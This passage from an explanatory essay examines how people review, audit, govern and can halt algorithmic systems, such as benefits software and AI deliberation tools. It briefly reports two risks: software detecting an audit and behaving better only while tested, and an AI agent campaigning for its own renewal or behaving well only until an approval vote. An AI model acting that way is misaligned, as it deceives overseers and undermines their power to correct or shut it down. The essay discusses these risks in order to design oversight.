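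The time a review takes is easy to measure. If a caseworker needs six minutes to check an award properly, checking 200 awards a day takes 20 hours, so the office needs three caseworkers or must send fewer cases for review. The number of cases that need review depends partly on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. For 200 awards, the difference is about 19 cases a day, or nearly two hours' work.

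Reviewers also need the right information in front of them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that software should display each figure it reads, the figure's exact place in the document, any rule used to convert it, and a confidence level. Marta's caseworker would then see the word "overtime" next to the income figure without having to search for the payslip.

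Reviewers lose competence without practice, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends that they regularly do the task without the machine. This would also slow the loss of skill that makes automation hard to reverse. To counter automation bias, the paper suggests that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. That takes longer than checking a finished answer, so it probably makes sense only for decisions with serious consequences, such as ending someone's benefits.

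An office can test whether reviewers catch errors by slipping cases with known errors into their queue. If it plants 50 in a month and the reviewers catch 20, they are probably missing more than half of the real errors of that kind too. It can also compare how often reviewers override the software with how often the software is wrong. If 5% of awards are wrong, a reviewer who never changes one isn't really reviewing them.

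An override rate of 5% wouldn't prove much by itself, because the reviewer might be changing the wrong cases. The paper on financial documents therefore recommends counting four results separately: errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer changed, and unclear cases the reviewer passed on to someone else. In Marta's office, a high count of accepted errors could mean that caseworkers need more time, while many changes to correct outputs could mean that they distrust the program too much. If the office doesn't have the resources to fix either problem, it could follow Green's argument and stop using the program for those decisions.

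## Groups that set the goals and can stop the system

A caseworker who reviews Marta's food benefit can't change the rules and weights set long before the case came up. Claimants didn't choose the caseworker, can't tell her what to argue for, and can't replace her. More reviewers would help the office apply its rules and weights accurately, but claimants would still have no part in setting them.

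Other proposals give groups a role in setting or changing a system's goals, or in withdrawing the system. How much bargaining power a group gains depends on who takes part, who chooses the questions, whether anyone has to act on the answers, and whether the group can switch the system off.

### Society in the loop

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) writes that a human in the loop notices and corrects a system's mistakes, and can be held responsible if it causes harm. Rahwan thinks this works when everybody shares the goal, as with an autopilot landing a plane safely. But software that steers millions of driverless cars has to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, and no operator has the standing to decide how much each group should bear.

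He proposes combining a human in the loop with a social contract, the idea in political philosophy that a government's authority rests on an agreement among the people it governs. Society would have to agree which values should take priority in the software when they conflict, and who benefits and who bears the burdens. Regulators already do something similar with speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent every road accident but make cars useless, so they look for a balance the public will accept and adjust it as they learn.

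People could state their values through surveys. Rahwan and his co-authors asked the public how driverless cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, and by 2017 they had collected over 30 million decisions. Voting rules could then combine conflicting answers. The philosopher Derek Leben instead bases the decision on what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Suppose braking leaves the passenger with a 5% risk of death and the pedestrian with 45%, while swerving leaves each of them with 30%. Braking has the lower total risk, but under Leben's rule the car would swerve because nobody then faces a risk above 30%.

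Rahwan would have auditors check compliance by testing what a system does instead of reading its code, since discrimination often emerges only when an algorithm runs on real data. For example, an auditor could send invented applications to a hiring program. But software might detect a test and perform better during it, as the "defeat devices" in some cars did during emissions checks. Rahwan therefore wants auditors to monitor systems in real use as well, perhaps with the help of other programs.

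Rahwan acknowledges several unsolved problems. Lawyers and ethicists can recognize a violation of rights but can't always describe it in terms an engineer can program. "Fairness" has several mathematical definitions. Harm to third parties is hard to measure, and a system that keeps learning may drift away from the agreed trade-off. Rahwan also takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that nobody can be well informed about every policy, but replies that experts can't dictate a society's values.

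Stating their values also doesn't give people power over a system. A carmaker can learn what people think from millions of survey answers, but it doesn't have to act on them, and it was the researchers who wrote the dilemmas. Rahwan points out that citizens can replace the key people in a government. He calls for regulation and industry standards for algorithms outside government, but doesn't otherwise explain how citizens could do the same with them.

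The public has sometimes changed an algorithm's weights. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans remade the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The formula used in the early 2000s considered time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect, and critics thought it unfair to older people and some demographic groups. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

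### A rule that players voted for

A machine might find an acceptable formula faster if its objective were to win votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online investment game for four players.

In each round, players receive coins, privately decide how many to put in a shared fund, and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One player always gets 10 coins a round. The other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group.

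Suppose the poorer players get 4 coins each and put in all of them, while the rich player puts in 5 out of 10. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Koster and colleagues used three standard rules for dividing it:

| Rule | Basis for the split | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
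| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule had a drawback. With equal shares, a player who put in one coin got only 0.4 of a coin back from it, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the rich player didn't.

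To find a better rule, the researchers collected data from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate how they played. An AI system then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust its rule until it won as many of these virtual players' votes as possible. The researchers tested the resulting rule on real people, added the new data, and repeated the process.

In the main experiments, new players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted on which one to use in a final paid game. A rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

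| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had up to an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They faced the AI only in games where the poorer players had 4 coins. Compared with the AI, they were too lenient with the rich player and gave poorer players too little credit for generous contributions.

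The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It wasn't the favourite in the most unequal groups, where it got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result too close to show a clear preference for either.

In unequal groups, the rule trained on simulated self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. Real rich players responded by keeping their coins, which left the whole group worse off. The majority could outvote the rich player but couldn't make that player contribute. The power to withhold coins therefore worked like a good disagreement point, a protection that a minority with nothing to withhold would not have.

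Koster and colleagues warn that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority", favouring a majority at a minority's expense. They think this matters less in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. Designers could add constraints that protect particular groups, although the researchers neither recommend nor oppose this. They also reject "AI government", in which machines would make policy without human intervention. They think the AI should only suggest policies, and elected people should decide whether to adopt them. They gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds to make its rule easier to inspect, so a simple chart can show how contributions determine payments.

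The players had less control than the word "democratic" suggests. Researchers chose the game, the rival rules and the goal of winning a majority, and players couldn't propose rules. But the players tried both options before choosing, which families in Boston couldn't do with their timetable.

### Votes that leave something for the minority

A different way of counting votes can protect minorities without a special rule for each group. Suppose 100 residents have €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €20,000 each. Sixty vote for five sports projects and forty vote for five arts projects. If the projects with the most votes win, all the money goes to sport. Under the Method of Equal Shares, each resident instead gets €1,000 of the budget to spend on projects they support, so the sports fans can fund three projects and the arts fans two.

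*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how Kultur Komitee, a Swiss group that decides which cultural projects to fund, used this method to distribute a budget of 190,000 francs. Compared with the calculated result of choosing projects by popularity alone, the method funded more projects and spread the money slightly more evenly among voters. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone gets the same, was 0.14 instead of 0.17. For bargaining power, it matters more that the members agreed early on to give voting and discussion equal weight and could revise the algorithm's result afterwards.

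According to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Swiss city of Aarau and several Polish cities have also adopted fairer voting methods, and more voters saw a project they supported win.

AI could also fill in the votes of people who stay at home. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes simulations of 363 budget votes and elections, in which more than 50,000 AI "personas" estimated how absent voters would have voted. Wrong guesses distorted the results less under fair voting methods than under ordinary majority voting. But some people abstain on purpose to show that they reject all the options, and an AI that votes for them takes away that way of refusing.

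### The Habermas Machine

A group needs a shared position before it can bargain together. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

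Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and pick the most promising drafts. The members then ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

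The comparison with human mediators involved 439 of the participants. One person in each group acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. That margin is modest, and the mediators weren't professionals, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds.

Discussion through the machine also brought group members closer to agreement. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But there were signs of similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

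Minorities fared better than a simple vote would suggest. When members disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of the group. In the researchers' analysis of the text, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Two hundred people representative of the UK population also used the machine in an online citizens' assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may agree on a false statement.

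*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around reaching a consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with their freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers' choice of target, training data and voting method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Any objective function has a similar problem, although members of these groups could at least criticise a draft and rank the alternatives.

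AI facilitation may also make a group less representative of the public. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The model that predicts members' rankings may also be more accurate for some members than for others. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give the example of people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

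They also consider much larger groups. If an AI summarised 1,000 opinions at once, nobody could easily tell whether it had invented some of them. They would instead divide the people into 100 tables of ten, produce a statement of common ground for each table, and then combine these statements ten at a time. Participants could inspect the result at every stage, though the idea still needs testing.

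The experiments can't show whether such agreement would hold if people had something to lose. Nobody had to give anything up by endorsing a statement, and a group that favours a higher minimum wage hasn't made any employer pay it. A union could use the machine to agree on its demands, but it would still need the power to strike.

### Approval that runs out

None of the groups in these experiments could stop a system that was already running. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a way for people to do this. An AI agent would get computing power only for a limited period, and the people it affects would have to approve each renewal.

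Each person who passes an identity check holds some governance currency, which they can spend in one market to authorise the agent or in another to halt it. For each side, the mechanism takes the square root of every contribution, adds up the roots and squares the total. If five supporters spend 4 units each, their side scores (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or 100. A single opponent who spends 36 units scores 36. The opponent loses despite spending more than the supporters' combined 20 units, because the formula gives extra weight to the number of people on a side.

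The agent runs if its supporters reach a minimum score and have a large enough lead. It needs a bigger lead to start than to continue, which stops it from switching on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. Suppose it needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. In this example the lead is 64, so the agent starts. If one supporter drops out, the lead falls to 28 and the agent keeps running. If a second drops out, the sides tie at 36 and the agent stops.

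An approval becomes a signed digital licence for a set amount of computation. The chip checks the licence and stops work when the allowance runs out or the licence expires. Safety evaluators set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The company that runs the agent puts up a bond, which goes to objectors if an investigation confirms they were harmed.

This would be a real off switch, but so far it exists only in theory, and it leaves the company with a lot of power because the company sets the scores needed to start, continue and halt. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected and who holds the key that signs licences. Money still matters, because a single opponent with 144 units to spend could outscore all five supporters. Chandra and colleagues accept that the formula only partly corrects for wealth.

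Objecting is also expensive. If the agent runs, both sides' contributions fund its operation and oversight, so defeated opponents help pay for the agent they opposed. Compensation from the bond goes only to harmed people who had paid to object, so those who couldn't afford to object would get none of it. As long as the company stays within the approved limits, its liability can't exceed the bond, even if the harm does. That cap is supposed to persuade companies to join, since few would otherwise volunteer to let outsiders halt their product. Regulators could also make the scheme compulsory, or a co-operative could adopt it for its own members.

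Chandra and colleagues see manipulation as the main unsolved problem. A capable agent could campaign for its own renewal, or behave well only until the vote. They suggest settling claims by verified results instead of popular feeling, which helps only where somebody can establish the facts. They also suggest that a halt should only pause an agent for review, so that a hostile campaign couldn't shut it down instantly.

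They judge that the scheme suits an agent with a definite community, reversible effects and results that outsiders can check, such as one that allocates a town's electricity. They rate public benefits as a medium fit and rule out weapons and general consumer chatbots.

### Permission before a system arrives

Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that software that allocates welfare or housing exercises public power, so the people subject to it must authorise it through institutions that represent them. Under their proposal, tenant councils, tribal governments and other local bodies could approve or reject such tools within their own domains before anyone installs them. Local governments could turn down federal money that required them to use one. Individuals could refuse systems that threatened their freedom of conscience, without having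 to prove that harm had occurred.

This would give groups a veto while they can still manage without the software, which is when a veto is easiest to use. But it is an argument about what American constitutional law should require, and courts would have to accept it. Constitutional limits apply mainly to governments, so a tenant council that wanted to reject a private landlord's rent-setting program would have a harder case. Local control also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a council might represent some of its tenants poorly.

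### Scandinavian participatory design

Scandinavian unions pursued a more practical form of control in the 1970s, when they feared that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled. They worked with researchers on participatory design, in which the people who will use a technology help create it. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviving this tradition for AI.

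The designers learned how people did their jobs, and the workers learned what computers could do. The researchers also thought of a computer as a tool for a skilled worker to use, rather than a system that directs the worker. A program that issues the rota on a hospital ward would be a system that directs the worker. If nurses and programmers designed the program together, they might prefer one that shows who could swap with whom and lets the nurses settle the final rota.

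Elmqvist and colleagues want people to take part throughout an AI system's life, because its behaviour depends on data and can change in use. In one of their examples, Danish high-school students label the emotions in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, train a model on the labels, and test and improve it. The classes decide what a good example is. But the work takes time that schools rarely have, and the community of teachers around it hasn't grown beyond the pilot school.

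Many projects that call themselves participatory give people much less control. Elmqvist and colleagues cite research by Delgado and colleagues, who found that people usually join after developers have made the main design decisions. Corbett and colleagues found that most projects inform or consult people without sharing control. Cost also limits what a community can influence. Training a large general model can cost over a billion dollars, so Elmqvist and colleagues focus on systems built on top of one, though the company that owns the underlying model can still change it.

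Strong unions and worker protections supported the original movement. Elmqvist and colleagues, most of whom work at Aarhus University, acknowledge that Denmark still has unusually good conditions for their approach. In a warehouse without a union, managers could run the same workshops and ignore the results. A union agreement that requires the employer to negotiate any change would make the results much harder to ignore.

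### Tools for organising a group

AI could also help people who have no such organisation. In a large block of flats, a tenants' group might use an AI system to interview each household privately, identify shared complaints and draft a joint demand. Tenants who are afraid to criticise the landlord in a meeting might speak more freely if they trust whoever runs the system to keep their answers secret.

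Some tools already do part of this work. On Pol.is, people submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups those with similar opinions and shows where the groups agree. It can handle far more people than a meeting can, but votes on separate statements reveal little about people's reasons. Participants also have to keep coming back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them, which would let busy people take part. However, a tenant may not feel bound by a concession her representative made in her absence.

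Better software can't remove every reason to bluff. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each privately know what a deal is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. An AI mediator faces the same limit unless it can verify what people tell it.

### Which groups could say no

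The proposals differ most in whether a group's decision binds anyone:

| Proposal | Who takes part | Who sets the agenda | Does the result bind? | Can the group stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society in the loop | The public, through surveys, votes and regulators | Left open | Only if a law or standard says so | Only through government |
| Democratic AI | Players of the game | Researchers | Yes, for the final game | No |
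| Kultur Komitee's vote | Members | Partly the members | Yes | They can revise its result |
| Habermas Machine | Members of a small group | The organiser | No | They can reject a statement |
| Authorise and halt markets | Verified people the agent affects | Largely the company | Yes, through the chip | Yes, pending a review |
| Local permission | Councils and other local bodies | The local body | Yes, if courts agree | Yes, by refusing it |
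| Participatory design | Workers or users, with designers | Often the employer or developer | Only with an agreement behind it | Rarely, without a union |

A group could combine several of these approaches. For example, claimants might use a Habermas Machine to agree on how the benefits office should treat overtime. A law could then require the office to negotiate over their proposal and let them halt the program if the office refused.

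Even then, the power to halt the program would be of little use if nobody could calculate benefits without it. Claimants who stopped it in December might get no money in January and would soon have to give in. The law could prevent this by requiring the office to keep paying last month's amounts during a halt. Marta would then have $400 a month to live on while the talks continued, and the office would be paying out-of-date awards until it agreed on a new rule.
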